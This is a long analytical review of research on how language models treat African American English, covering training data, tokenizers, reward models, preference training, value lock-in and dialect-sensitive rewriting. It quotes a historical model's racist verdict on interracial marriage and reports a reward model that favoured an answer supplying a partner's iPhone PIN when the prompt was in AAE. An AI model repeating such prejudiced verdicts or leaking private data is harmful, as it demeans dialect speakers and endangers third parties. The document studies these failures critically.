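The AAE that survives is often a poor sample of how people talk. About 12% of the AAE documents in C4 shared substantial passages with hip-hop lyrics. Three AAE speakers trained in linguistics also read a sample and judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Most of those texts did not seem to be written by a human, and others were company posts imitating AAE, such as one that told readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. The readers considered about a quarter of the texts stereotypical, but they agreed little on which ones.

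The percentages for whole collections are rough. The readers found AAE features in only 23% of the documents that the classifier rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names such as Lil Wayne. The classifier would also miss a few lines of AAE dialogue in a novel otherwise written in SAE. Even if the true share were ten times the estimate, AAE would make up less than 2% of the documents in any of these collections.

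Deas and colleagues did not train any models, so their evidence covers only the training text, not its effect on models. The scarcity of AAE in that text could plausibly cause poor comprehension, because a model trained on few examples of "finna" has little chance to learn what it means. Scarcity explains prejudice less well. An obscenity filter will usually leave politely worded contempt for AAE speakers in the training text.

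### How tokenizers split dialect spellings

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. The most common type starts from single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Frequent words therefore become single tokens, while rarer spellings stay in pieces. In an example from *The Dialect Tax*, "building" is one token, but "buildin'" is split into "build", "in" and an apostrophe.

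Across seven tokenizers, tweets in AAE needed an average of 0.07 more tokens per word than their SAE translations, or about 70 extra tokens per 1,000 words. This is a small cost to a user who pays by the token. In a separate set of texts produced by grammatical rules, Appalachian and Chicano English also needed more tokens than SAE, while Indian and Singaporean English needed fewer. The paper points out that this order loosely follows the groups' incomes, but with so few dialects this may be a coincidence.

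The study tested whether the splitting causes wrong answers by giving nine models the ReDial problems one character at a time, so neither "building" nor "buildin'" had the advantage of a ready-made token. If the splitting had caused the accuracy gap, the gap should have shrunk, but it grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall. AAE also remained harder to predict in 93% of the pairs, the same percentage as with ordinary tokens.

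The models' internal states still differed by dialect. A simple classifier could tell from a model's internal state just before its answer whether the problem had been in AAE or SAE. Its accuracy was at least 99% in every model with ordinary tokens and above 86% with single characters, compared with 50% for guessing.

This makes it unlikely that splitting a user's message into tokens is the main cause of the gap. The tokenizer could still have contributed during training, because these models learned all their parameters from text split in the ordinary way. If "buildin'" was harder to learn from in three pieces, the effect would already be in the parameters, and changing the splits afterwards would not undo it. To rule that out, someone would have to train a model on characters from the start.

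### What a model would learn from each text

*The Dialect Tax* also compared what a model would learn from the two versions of a problem. It measured error on a document as the logarithm of the model's perplexity. The document's gradient lists, for each parameter, how much this error would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, so if two documents have similar gradients, training on either would change the model in similar ways.

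Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients g and h point in the same direction:

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (|g| |h|)

A similarity of 1 means that two gradients point in the same direction, and 0 means that their directions are unrelated. For a model with only two parameters, the gradients (2, 1) and (1, 2) have a similarity of 0.8. Real gradients have billions of entries, so the study compressed each to 8,192 numbers while approximately preserving these similarities.

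These are the average similarities between an SAE problem and other texts, in nine models that had only been pre-trained:

| Text compared with an SAE problem | Similarity |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
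| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

Two versions of one problem thus gave less similar gradients than two unrelated problems in SAE. *The Dialect Tax* interprets this as a sign that AAE is harder for models to learn from. The models did predict AAE less well, with an error about 0.56 higher per token and so a perplexity about 75% higher. But low gradient similarity means only that the two texts would change the model in different ways, not that the model would learn less from one of them.

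The baseline of two SAE problems is also a demanding standard, because they share spelling conventions and often the standard phrases of a test question. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting exact spellings, so even a model that perfectly understood both the SAE and dialect versions of a problem would learn different things from "running" and "runnin'".

The similarity measure depends heavily on a text's form. Alternating capitals change neither the words nor the grammar, yet they gave the lowest similarity in the table. In a later experiment, none of the altered versions of the SAE problems lowered accuracy by more than 1.23 points, while AAE lowered it by 3.09. A text can therefore have a very unusual gradient and still lower accuracy only slightly. The similarity between the two versions of a problem was also nearly uncorrelated with whether a model solved both (−0.013 across all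 the models).

Some developers publish copies of a model saved during training, which researchers can use to study when it acquires prejudices. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues examined more than 780 such copies. They counted how often a model gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", than to the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy". In OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, while the model was also learning basic language skills, and changed little after that.

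The preference tended to be stronger when the words of a stereotype occurred together more often in the training text. This correlation appeared within the first few thousand steps and held after the researchers controlled for how common each word was. This fits the idea that a model learns a stereotype the same way it learns any other frequent combination of words.

Post-training changed these preferences only slightly. In three model families, the preference for racial stereotypes fell a little, while the preference for stereotypes about professions rose in two families and fell in the third. Yahia and colleagues scrambled a model's representation of the group's name, which weakened its preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original internal state at one position to see how much of the preference returned. States copied from the model before post-training restored about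 as much of the preference as the post-trained model's own states, which suggests that post-training left the underlying associations in place.

All of these sentences name a group, so the study tested overt bias, not reactions to dialect. The models were also small. Still, the study suggests that post-training would have to undo a lot to remove prejudice.

### Reward models and AAE

Post-training could also add bias. If a reward model gives lower scores to text in AAE, training on those scores will push the language model away from the dialect.

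*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. It used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAE, then checked whether each model still scored the better answer higher. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant in 12. When a prompt in SAE asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model gave a higher score to an answer that supplied a PIN.

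All 17 models also gave higher scores to SAE answers than to the same answers in machine-made AAE, usually by a wide margin. This held even when the prompt was in AAE, so a language model trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE prompts in SAE.

The penalty largely disappeared when people had written the AAE texts. On 2,365 such texts, mostly tweets, paired with SAE translations, six reward models favored SAE, nine favored AAE and two showed no significant preference. The large penalty may therefore have been partly due to awkward text, since AAE speakers had rated the output of one of the translation programs only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written texts are also an imperfect test, because they came without prompts and reward models normally score responses to prompts. Mire and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call for pairs of answers written by AAE speakers.

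*The Dialect Tax* avoids some of this by using the ReDial problems, which people had rewritten in AAE, and attaching the same correct answer to both versions. Ten reward models showed only small differences, and the direction varied by subject. On average, they scored the answer higher with the SAE version for programming and with the AAE version for logic and planning. The models also scored single words as answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. They scored words found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", above words found only in the SAE texts, such as "calculate". This is weak evidence about dialect, because neither word is a sensible answer and the two words differ in meaning.

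The evidence that reward models score answers in AAE less accurately is therefore stronger than the evidence that they penalize AAE itself. Neither study used its reward models to train a language model, so it is unknown how much of the error reaches a finished chatbot.

### Preference training on Llama 3

Hofmann and colleagues found less overt bias, but not less covert bias, in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version of this comparison by applying different kinds of preference training to one model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and repeating the matched-guise probe each time. The training used Anthropic's collection of paired answers, in which people had marked the more helpful or less harmful answer in each pair.

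Their main method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model. For each pair it minimizes:

−log σ(β log(p_c / p_c,ref) − β log(p_r / p_r,ref))

Here p_c and p_r are the probabilities that the model gives the chosen and the rejected answer, and "ref" marks the same probabilities before training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the starting model. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss does not measure how the model describes a person who writes in AAE, so training would change those descriptions only if the answer pairs happened to be relevant to them.

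The team also tried ORPO, which compares the odds of the two answers without referring to the starting model. They tried RLOO as well, which has the model write several answers and rewards each by how far its score exceeds the average of the others. All three methods trained only an adapter. For each model, the researchers plotted each adjective's association score against how favorable people consider it.

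The curves kept roughly the same shape under every method. Training for three passes through the data or on two other preference datasets did not change this. Training on 74,806 examples that GPT-3.5 had translated into AAE, to test whether exposure to the dialect would help, did not change it either. Mistral, another open model, started with a different curve and changed even less.

"Hardly moved" describes the pattern of scores better than it describes the individual scores. After DPO, the average association score for the translated tweets rose by 0.175, so the ratio of a typical adjective's probability after AAE to its probability after SAE rose by about 19%. A uniform shift across adjectives would move the whole curve up without making AAE speakers look better or worse relative to SAE speakers than before. It is hard to tell how uniform the shift was, because the paper calls the reported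 spread a standard deviation in one place and a variance in another.

When Barnhart and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama on 100,000 examples of instructions and responses, the rise from DPO was only 0.053. They conclude that this supervised fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases, but their evidence is weaker than that word suggests. The average score for occupations changed more with prior fine-tuning (0.077) than without it (−0.022), though the changes were much more uniform. The appendix also lists different settings for the two runs. The run after fine-tuning used a different optimizer and batches twice as large, so it made half as many updates on the same data.

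Their results differ from those of 2024 in two ways. Llama linked AAE with both very favorable and very unfavorable adjectives, and SAE with neutral ones, whereas the older models' strongest covert associations were almost all negative. When the prompt named race, Llama's strongest associations with Black people were unfavorable on average, even after preference training, while GPT-3.5's had been very favorable. Two other results agree with the earlier comparison: overt scores moved more than covert ones, and there was a tendency to link AAE with less prestigious jobs, at least in tweets that were not translations of each other.

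The covert associations may have persisted partly because much of the training was weak. The appendix to *Aligning to What?* gives the average scores that two reward models assigned to each model's answers. On one, the original Llama scored 0.062, and Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's fully post-trained version, scored 0.095. DPO reached only 0.071, about a quarter of the way, while RLOO reached 0.064 and ORPO stayed at 0.062. On the other reward model, ORPO and RLOO scored slightly below the original Llama. Because much of the training barely improved the model's answers, it is a poor test of whether better answers come with less prejudice.

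Llama 3 Instruct is therefore the more informative case. Its curve was the flattest for the translated tweets, so it distinguished less between good and bad adjectives, but it now associated nearly all of them more with SAE than with AAE. Barnhart and colleagues regard this as a new bias. The probe covers only a fixed list of adjectives, so the result could also mean that the model expects words outside that list after AAE. Meta changed many things between the two versions, so the comparison cannot show which part of post-training flattened the curve.

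### Changing the training to test a cause

*The Dialect Tax* concludes that the gap accumulates at every step of a model's development, but its measurements show only that AAE and SAE differ at every step. The study acknowledges that it cannot identify when the gap enters because it trained no models. Researchers need models that differ in only one part of their training to establish a cause.

Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in 25 models that differed only in the recipe for their training text. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter rated highest raised the stereotype score by 3.7 percentage points for one text collection and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. These effects are hard to distinguish from chance, because the same score varied by 3.94 points among ten smaller models that differed only in the random numbers used in training.

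For dialect, the closest experiment is by Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*. They continued the pre-training of three open models on 20 million tokens of English from 18 places, including Nigeria, India and Jamaica, and then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. One of their tests was a standard set of language tasks in SAE and in a rule-made version of AAE:

| Model | SAE / AAE before | SAE / AAE after more pre-training | SAE / AAE after fine-tuning |
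|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.4 / 56.1 | 59.1 / 50.3 | 64.0 / 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.9 / 43.2 | 46.6 / 38.8 | 49.3 / 43.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.8 / 52.8 | 50.6 / 42.3 | 50.8 / 43.7 |

The gap ended up smaller in all three models, but in Llama and Gemma this was mostly because they got worse at SAE. Only Qwen became much better at AAE. The extra pre-training on varied English lowered its AAE score, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then raised it. No model had the fine-tuning without the extra pre-training, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Three kinds of preference training afterwards changed the AAE scores by less than 2 points. Painter and colleagues conclude that the earlier stages determine performance on dialect tests, and their results support this for AAE.

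Training on more text can help a model whatever dialect the text is in. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, warns that unless researchers control the amount of text, they cannot tell whether a change came from the kind of text or the amount. For AAE, a fair test would compare two models trained on equally large collections, one with much more everyday AAE in place of some SAE, and then given the same post-training. It would also need to measure accuracy and prejudice separately, because larger versions of GPT-2 predicted AAE better than smaller ones without becoming less prejudiced against its speakers.

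## The argument that fixed parameters freeze social norms

A stereotype that a model learns early in pre-training can survive post-training, and it then lasts as long as the developer keeps using those parameters. Some researchers infer from this that language models could hold back social change. They call the danger value lock-in, meaning that the norms of one time or group persist because a technology keeps reproducing them.

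### The argument

Bender and Gebru (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warned of "value-lock", in which technology that relies on language models "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". In the same year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, borrowed the phrase "frozen moments" from the theorist Donna Haraway to describe temporary social arrangements that become fixed in a new technology. Together, the two papers make roughly this argument:

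1. Text records the social norms of the time when people wrote it.
2. Training turns the patterns in that text into parameters, which then stay fixed.
3. Many people use the resulting model, so its output repeats those norms widely.
4. People who keep meeting old norms are slower to adopt new ones, and developers train later models partly on what those people write.

If all four premises hold, a society that relies on language models changes its norms more slowly than it otherwise would.

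Bender and Gebru's main example is the Black Lives Matter movement. As it grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and more quickly, and also wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained before these changes would have learned from less complete accounts of the earlier shootings. Weidinger and colleagues mention "queer", a word that many people once considered a slur and LGBT people have reclaimed. A model trained on older text might still treat the word as an insult.

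Norms also keep changing after any correction. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes norms as "dynamic equilibria" that people continually renegotiate. Its example is remote work, which many employers considered unprofessional before the COVID-19 pandemic and now accept. A model trained mostly on text from before 2020 might therefore advise a job applicant not to ask about it. Stańczak and colleagues note that researchers have done a lot of work on updating the facts in a model but much less on updating its norms.

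None of these papers tests whether language models slow social change. They argue from examples, so each premise needs evidence of its own.

### Models trained only on old text

Several teams have trained models only on old text, which is the most direct way to find out whether a model inherits the norms of its training text. The largest in these studies is Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930.

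In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) turned 12 moral questions from long-running opinion surveys into unfinished sentences and had Talkie complete them. It completed a sentence about marriage between a man and a woman of different races with "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". It called both spanking a misbehaving child and the death penalty for murder "justifiable". The researchers sampled many completions for each sentence, discarded the incoherent or obscure ones, and favored the most common position among the rest. The published answers are therefore typical of Talkie's usable answers, but they do not show how often its answers contradicted one another.

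Models in other languages also inherit prejudices from their training text. Kocur (2026) trained the *Wieszcz-XIX* models, which have up to 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, and warns that they reproduce the prejudices of the period, including antisemitic statements. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. These warnings are weaker evidence than a comparison with models trained on modern text would be, because modern text also contains antisemitism and sexism.

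Talkie's developers also released a good comparison model, which has the same architecture and training budget but was trained on modern web text. Yakura and colleagues instead compared Talkie with GPT-5.5, which differs from it in size, style and much else, and they recommend the matched model for future work. Even the matched models differ in more than the date of their training text, because Talkie was trained on books, newspapers, patents and court cases rather than web pages.

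Modern text easily leaks into these models. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that Talkie can name the US president of 1936, and that an earlier model of nineteenth-century London English writes "Digitized by Google". Post-training also introduces modern text, because developers usually rely on example answers or feedback from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this in their own model, which has a 1913 cutoff. They built its example answers from old documents and allowed only words from the source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the". Leakage should make a historical model's norms more modern, so it cannot explain Talkie's verdict on interracial marriage.

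The premise that text records the norms of its time therefore has good support, with one large qualification. The norms a model learns are those of the people whose writing survives and gets past the developer's filters. Yakura and colleagues caution that Talkie is not a sample of the people of 1930, because surviving text over-represents those who were literate and well connected. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, adds that a model of texts may not be a model of the minds behind them. The same selection affects modern text. GPT-2's developers chose its training pages by following links from Reddit, and Bender and Gebru cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men. They also point out that a model cannot learn from a movement that the media ignored.

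### Old text or present prejudice

A model may learn an old-fashioned prejudice from modern text. Matched-guise probing revealed covert associations that resembled the stereotypes of 1933, although most of the training text came from the modern web. One explanation is that the web includes old books and quotations from them. Another is that people still hold these associations and express them indirectly, for example by imitating AAE to make a character seem stupid.

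The second explanation seems more likely. RoBERTa, which was not trained on human feedback, had covert associations like those of 1933 but overt ones closest to the 2012 survey, although it learned both from the same text. The age of that text cannot explain the difference, but we would expect it if modern writers avoid insulting Black people by name and are less careful about how they portray Black speech.

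The two explanations call for different remedies. If the bias comes from old text, training on newer text will gradually correct it. If it comes from prejudice that people hold now, a model trained on newer text will learn it again, and the model accurately records a norm that has changed less than surveys suggest. Giving the matched-guise probe to Talkie and its modern twin, with pairs that differ only in grammar, would help decide between the explanations. A much stronger association in Talkie would suggest that the prejudice fades as the text gets newer.

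### What fixed parameters fix

The output of a model with fixed parameters can still change with context. For instance, if a user explains that a friend describes himself as "queer", the model may use the word as the friend does. The lock-in argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that no context a user is likely to supply will make the model depart from the old norm.

*Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) was an early study of how language models perform on text newer than their training data. It trained a model with 287 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on text from before the last months of 2017 and tested it on text from 2018 and 2019. The comparison model had the same design and amount of training text, but some of that text came from the test period. The outdated model's perplexity was 6% higher on one news collection, 8% higher on scientific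 abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection, and the gap widened as the test text got newer. The outdated model was worse at predicting terms such as "MeToo" and "BlackLivesMatter". Making the model larger did not help, and a smaller model trained on recent text could outperform one that was 60% larger and lacked it.

The researchers then looked at 287 words that had become much more common since the training period, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. These are the outdated model's perplexities on such words in news articles:

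| Occurrence of the new word in an article | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| First | 695 |
| Second, with the first still in the context | 76 |
| Second, with the first no longer in the context | 2,719 |

A single earlier use of the word made the next use far easier to predict, although no parameter had changed. The benefit disappeared once the earlier use had dropped out of the context. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute the improvement to copying, which limits what the result can prove about norms. A model that copies "MeToo" from the previous paragraph has not necessarily changed how it would describe a woman who reports harassment.

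Underwood (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found a limit to how well modern models can imitate writing from the past. Fine-tuning them on historical prose produced text that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still distinguish it from authentic historical writing. Underwood tentatively concludes that a reliable simulation of historical views may require pre-training on text from the period. Similarly, a model with outdated norms may not be able to fully adopt current ones. That task is easier, however, because a user can state a newer norm in the prompt, whereas a model must ignore most of what it has learned to write like a Victorian.

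Someone still has to tell the model that a norm has changed. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants, and who has never thought about dialect, gets the model's default ranking. People who know about the change are the most likely to mention it, so the old default mainly affects decisions by people who do not know or do not care.

Developers can also replace the parameters. Bender and Gebru doubted that even large corporations could afford to retrain their models fully and often enough to keep up with changing language. That part of the argument is weaker now, because developers have already replaced every model in the matched-guise study of 2024. Many norms change over decades, and a model that stays in service for a year or two cannot delay them for long by itself.

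Yet replacing the parameters has not removed the prejudice, which Törnberg still found in all 19 models tested in early 2026. A prejudice that reappears with each new set of parameters must come from something developers keep using, such as the same web pages, filters or kinds of example answers. The training process therefore explains much more of the persistence of dialect prejudice than fixed parameters do.

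Recent text may also be too scarce to outweigh older text. Bender and Gebru worry that new ways of describing events could get lost in the volume of training data. The risk depends on the collection. In Lazaridou and colleagues' larger news collection, which went back to 1969, articles from 2018 and 2019 made up 35% of the comparison model's training text because online news had grown so fast. In the other news collection, which began in 2007, the share was only 6%.

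### Whether repetition slows change

The premise that repetition slows change has the least evidence, though there is a plausible mechanism. Weidinger and colleagues note that many programs always pick the most probable next token, which can turn a majority usage into the only one. If 70% of sentences in the training text refer to a doctor of unstated gender as "he", such a program will write "he" 100% of the time.

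Now suppose that people's own use of "he" falls to 60%, and that a fifth of the sentences in the next training set come from the old model. The share of "he" in that set is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%, so most of the change is missing from the data. If the program had instead picked words in proportion to their probabilities, the share would be 62%. A developer can therefore change the size of this effect by changing how the program picks words or how much model-written text goes into the next training set.

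*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites two experiments in which models influenced people's views. In one, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on a policy issue. In the other, short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Neither result shows the kind of influence that would lock in existing norms, and the second experiment used a model to weaken long-held beliefs.

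The norms that models repeat also do not always lag behind the public's. Tomašev and colleagues cite a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that training on human feedback moved models toward the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated people. Such a model would put pressure on a user with more traditional views to change them. It may still entrench one group's norms, but those norms are not necessarily older ones.

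In a small test of how contact with old norms affects people, Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in the United States and Britain to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its moral verdicts. Before and after, participants rated on a 7-point scale how much people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 in the Talkie group and from 5.54 to 5.39 in the GPT-5.5 group. Participants in the Talkie group were not significantly more likely to report reconsidering their own values. Many participants challenged the model, often about race or the position of women.

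People who encounter an old norm may therefore reject it, but doing so was unusually easy here because the sessions lasted about 22 minutes and participants knew that the model's training text ended in 1930. A recruiter who reads a chatbot's comment that an applicant "seems less polished" isn't told that the comment may reflect an old norm.

### A mathematical model of the lag

Since nobody has measured lock-in across a society, Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of it. They consider a future in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that keeps a record of its user's values. Three quantities change over time:

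- V is the user's values.
- M is the assistant's record of those values.
- E is the set of values that would work best in the current social environment.

In the full model each is a list of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the mechanism. It could be a position on a scale from rejecting remote work to accepting it. Leaving out friends and random variation, the rules for each time step are:

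V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

E(t+1) = E(t) + v

The user's values move a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's record and a fraction w of the way toward the environment. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but they say it stands for the assistant's influence on the user. The fraction w measures how fast the user learns from experience. The record moves a fraction λ of the way toward the user's current values, and the environment drifts by v.

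After enough steps, all three quantities move at the same speed v, each a constant distance behind the next. These distances follow from the rules:

1. The record moves by λ(V − M) per step. For this to equal v, the record must trail the user by V − M = v/λ.
2. The user moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M) per step. For this to equal v, w(E − V) must equal v + αv/λ.
3. Dividing by w gives the user's lag behind the environment:

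E − V = v(1 + α/λ)/w

This agrees with the result in the paper, which writes the same quantity as v(α + λ)/(λw). The important term is α/λ. An influential assistant does little harm if its record is up to date, and a stale record does little harm if the assistant has no influence. The table shows the lag for v = 0.01 and w = 0.1:

| Assistant | α | λ | Lag E − V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.10 |
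| Fast updating | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Slow updating | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Very slow updating | 0.2 | 0.005 | 4.10 |
| No updating | 0.2 | 0 | grows without limit |

The slowly updating assistant makes the lag five times as large as it would be without an assistant.

The formula does not apply when λ = 0, because it would require dividing by zero. The record then stays at its first value M₀, and the user's values approach a weighted average of the record and the environment, (αM₀ + wE)/(α + w). This average moves at a speed of vw/(α + w). With the numbers above, that is a third of the environment's speed, so the lag grows by about 0.0067 per step forever. If the environment instead jumped once and then stood still, the user would cover a third of the distance and stop. Tomašev and colleagues do not solve this case, but their analysis supports the same conclusion, because the time users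 need to recover from a sudden change grows without limit as λ approaches zero.

Under steady drift, even this extreme case slows the user's change but doesn't stop it, because experience keeps pulling the user toward E.

### Simulations, and norms that depend on their followers

The team also simulated 1,000 users with assistants, usually for 10,000 steps. The users had values on 60 dimensions and were influenced by their friends. Those whose assistants had more influence ended up with values further from the environment. They also took longer after a sudden change to regain 90% of their earlier well-being, which the team measured by how well users' values fit the environment. Recovery times rose steeply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

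In one run with an extreme change at step 30, users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while users with α = 0.5 stayed far from the new norms until the run ended at step 150. Tomašev and colleagues describe the second group as trapped, but the run was too short to establish that. With the paper's usual settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, its equations imply that such users need about 130 steps to close roughly two thirds of the remaining gap. The paper proves that users eventually recover if all the settings are positive, so a permanent trap requires an assistant that never updates.

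The paper proves that, in this model, influence between friends does not change the average user's lag if the environment is the same for everyone, because the friends also have assistants and lag just as much.

A further version comes closest to the claim that models slow social change itself. In the basic rules, E drifts at the same speed whatever people think. But norms depend partly on the people who follow them, so the team let the environment also move toward the population's average values at a rate κ. Its long-run speed is then:

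speed of E = v / [1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)]

With κ = 0.1 and the other numbers as before, the environment moves at 0.005 per step without assistants and about 0.0017 with assistants that update slowly. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "double stagnation" for this pattern, in which users fall behind their institutions and the institutions slow down to match them.

They also simulated a remedy in which the assistant's influence falls whenever the user is far from the environment. This freed users from their old values, but if the record was still updating slowly, they went back to those values once the influence returned. Raising λ at the same time prevented this. A real assistant cannot observe the gap V − E, so it would need some indirect sign that its user was far from the environment.

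### What the mathematical model assumes

The numbers in these examples are invented, and Tomašev and colleagues did not estimate α, λ or w from data. Their model shows how lock-in could happen and which quantities matter, but not how large the effect is. It also assumes that everyone has an assistant and that no new generation replaces the old one, although generational change is one of the main ways norms shift.

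The paper also exaggerates the danger when λ = 0 by assuming that the assistant's pull on people's values stays at full strength even as they use it less. People delegate fewer tasks to an assistant when its record no longer fits them, and with the usual settings, use falls below 1% when V and M are one unit apart. If the pull weakened along with use, it would have an upper limit, and a steadily moving environment would eventually free the user from it. A slowly updating assistant is in some ways the more realistic danger. In the example with a lag of 0.5, the record is only 0.2 behind the user, and use stays above 80% because the two are out of date together.

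The formal model also doesn't represent whether a language model's parameters are fixed. M is a record of one user, which an assistant can store as text and add to each conversation. A language model with fixed parameters can therefore have a high λ, and one that its developer retrains every month can have a λ of zero if nobody updates the record.

Fixed parameters are better represented by an extension in which the developer's own values, C, also pull on the record. Tomašev and colleagues write that this would draw everyone toward C without slowing their adaptation. That is right if the environment is static, but the same equations imply that users fall further and further behind if it drifts steadily. For instance, if C pulls on the record as strongly as the user does, with λ = 0.05 and α and w as before, users' values move at half the speed of the environment. The lag stops growing only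 if the developer keeps revising C, which in practice means releasing models with newer norms.

Finally, the model treats E as the right direction of change. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that norms can also get worse, for example when people lose respect for human rights, and that keeping older norms could then protect users. If contempt for AAE speakers became more acceptable next year, a language model that kept this year's norms would treat them better than one updated to the new norms.

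## When a model should respond to who is speaking and when it should not

The problem in the matched-guise tests was that the models responded to dialect. But a model that ignored dialect altogether would misread habitual "be" and turn everybody's letters into the same standard English. So whether an adaptation method improves a model depends on which parts of the model's output it changes.

### One request in two dialects

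Suppose a tenant writes to a chatbot: "My landlord say I owe $1,450. The rent $1,200 and he be charging $75 every time it's late. It was late two times. He right? Help me write him back." Another tenant sends the same message in SAE.

Both tenants owe $1,200 + 2 × $75, or $1,350, so the landlord is asking for $100 too much. The chatbot should tell both of them so and give them the same advice about disputing the bill. To treat them equally, it has to know that "be charging" in AAE describes the landlord's regular practice.

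In the letter, however, the first tenant may want formal SAE because she expects the landlord to look down on anything else, or she may want to sound like herself because she has known him for ten years. The chatbot cannot infer which she wants from her dialect.

Now suppose the landlord gives both letters to a model and asks which tenant's lease to renew. The letters state the same facts, so the model should rate the tenants equally.

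| Part of the output | Should it change if only the dialect changes? |
|---|---|
| The amount owed | No |
| Advice about disputing the bill | No |
| The landlord's rating of the tenant | No |
| Tone and wording of the explanation | It may |
| Dialect of the letter | Only if the tenant wants it to |

The first three are judgments, meaning conclusions about facts, people or what to do. The last two are about how a reply is worded. One answer usually contains both, so the distinction applies to parts of an answer. It also has exceptions, because the user's wording is sometimes evidence about the question itself. A tenant who writes "flat" and "cheque" may live in Britain, where the law on late fees is different. The chatbot should ask where she lives, because if it guesses wrong, it will tell her the wrong law.

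A method of adaptation therefore has to pass two tests. When a tester changes only the dialect of a request, the model's accuracy, advice and ratings should stay the same. Speakers of the dialect should also find that the wording suits them, but a method that passed only this second test could still give them worse advice.

Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, call the two expectations invariance and adaptation. They asked 491 people in the United States about the short replies that email and messaging programs suggest. About as many said that suggestions should never adapt to dialect as said they always should. The AAE speakers were more open to adaptation, but there were only 14 of them. Some people wanted replies to match the sender's way of talking, while others wanted "correct" grammar or feared giving offense. When participants wrote their own replies to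 messages in AAE, they almost never used AAE. All of this disagreement is about wording, and the researchers did not ask whether a calculation or a rating should depend on dialect.

### Rewriting that removes the writer's voice

People often ask a chatbot to improve their writing, and it can remove features of their dialect along with the mistakes. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) measured this for Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English. In one of their examples, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest" becomes "Please complete the task & respond promptly".

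They took 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles, including 539 in American English for comparison. Five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters rewrote each text under three prompts, which produced 22,350 outputs. The researchers then searched for 108 regional expressions, or markers, and calculated for each output:

erasure rate = (markers in the original − markers in the output) / markers in the original

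If a text has three markers and its rewrite keeps one, the rate is 2/3, or 67%.

The paper reports an average removal rate of 10.26% across all outputs, but when the prompt asked for a more professional and grammatical text, the models removed 1,657 of 3,120 markers, or 53.1%. The texts contained only 624 markers in total (each counted five times in the 3,120, once per model), so at least 866 texts had none. The low average probably counts those texts as zeros, although the paper says it leaves them out. The 53.1% figure is the better guide to what happens to a regional expression when someone asks for a professional rewrite.

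Expressions of politeness and social position, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", disappeared 71.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for regional vocabulary. Navneet and colleagues argue that this loses information, because "kindly" conveys a respect for rank in Indian English that "please" does not.

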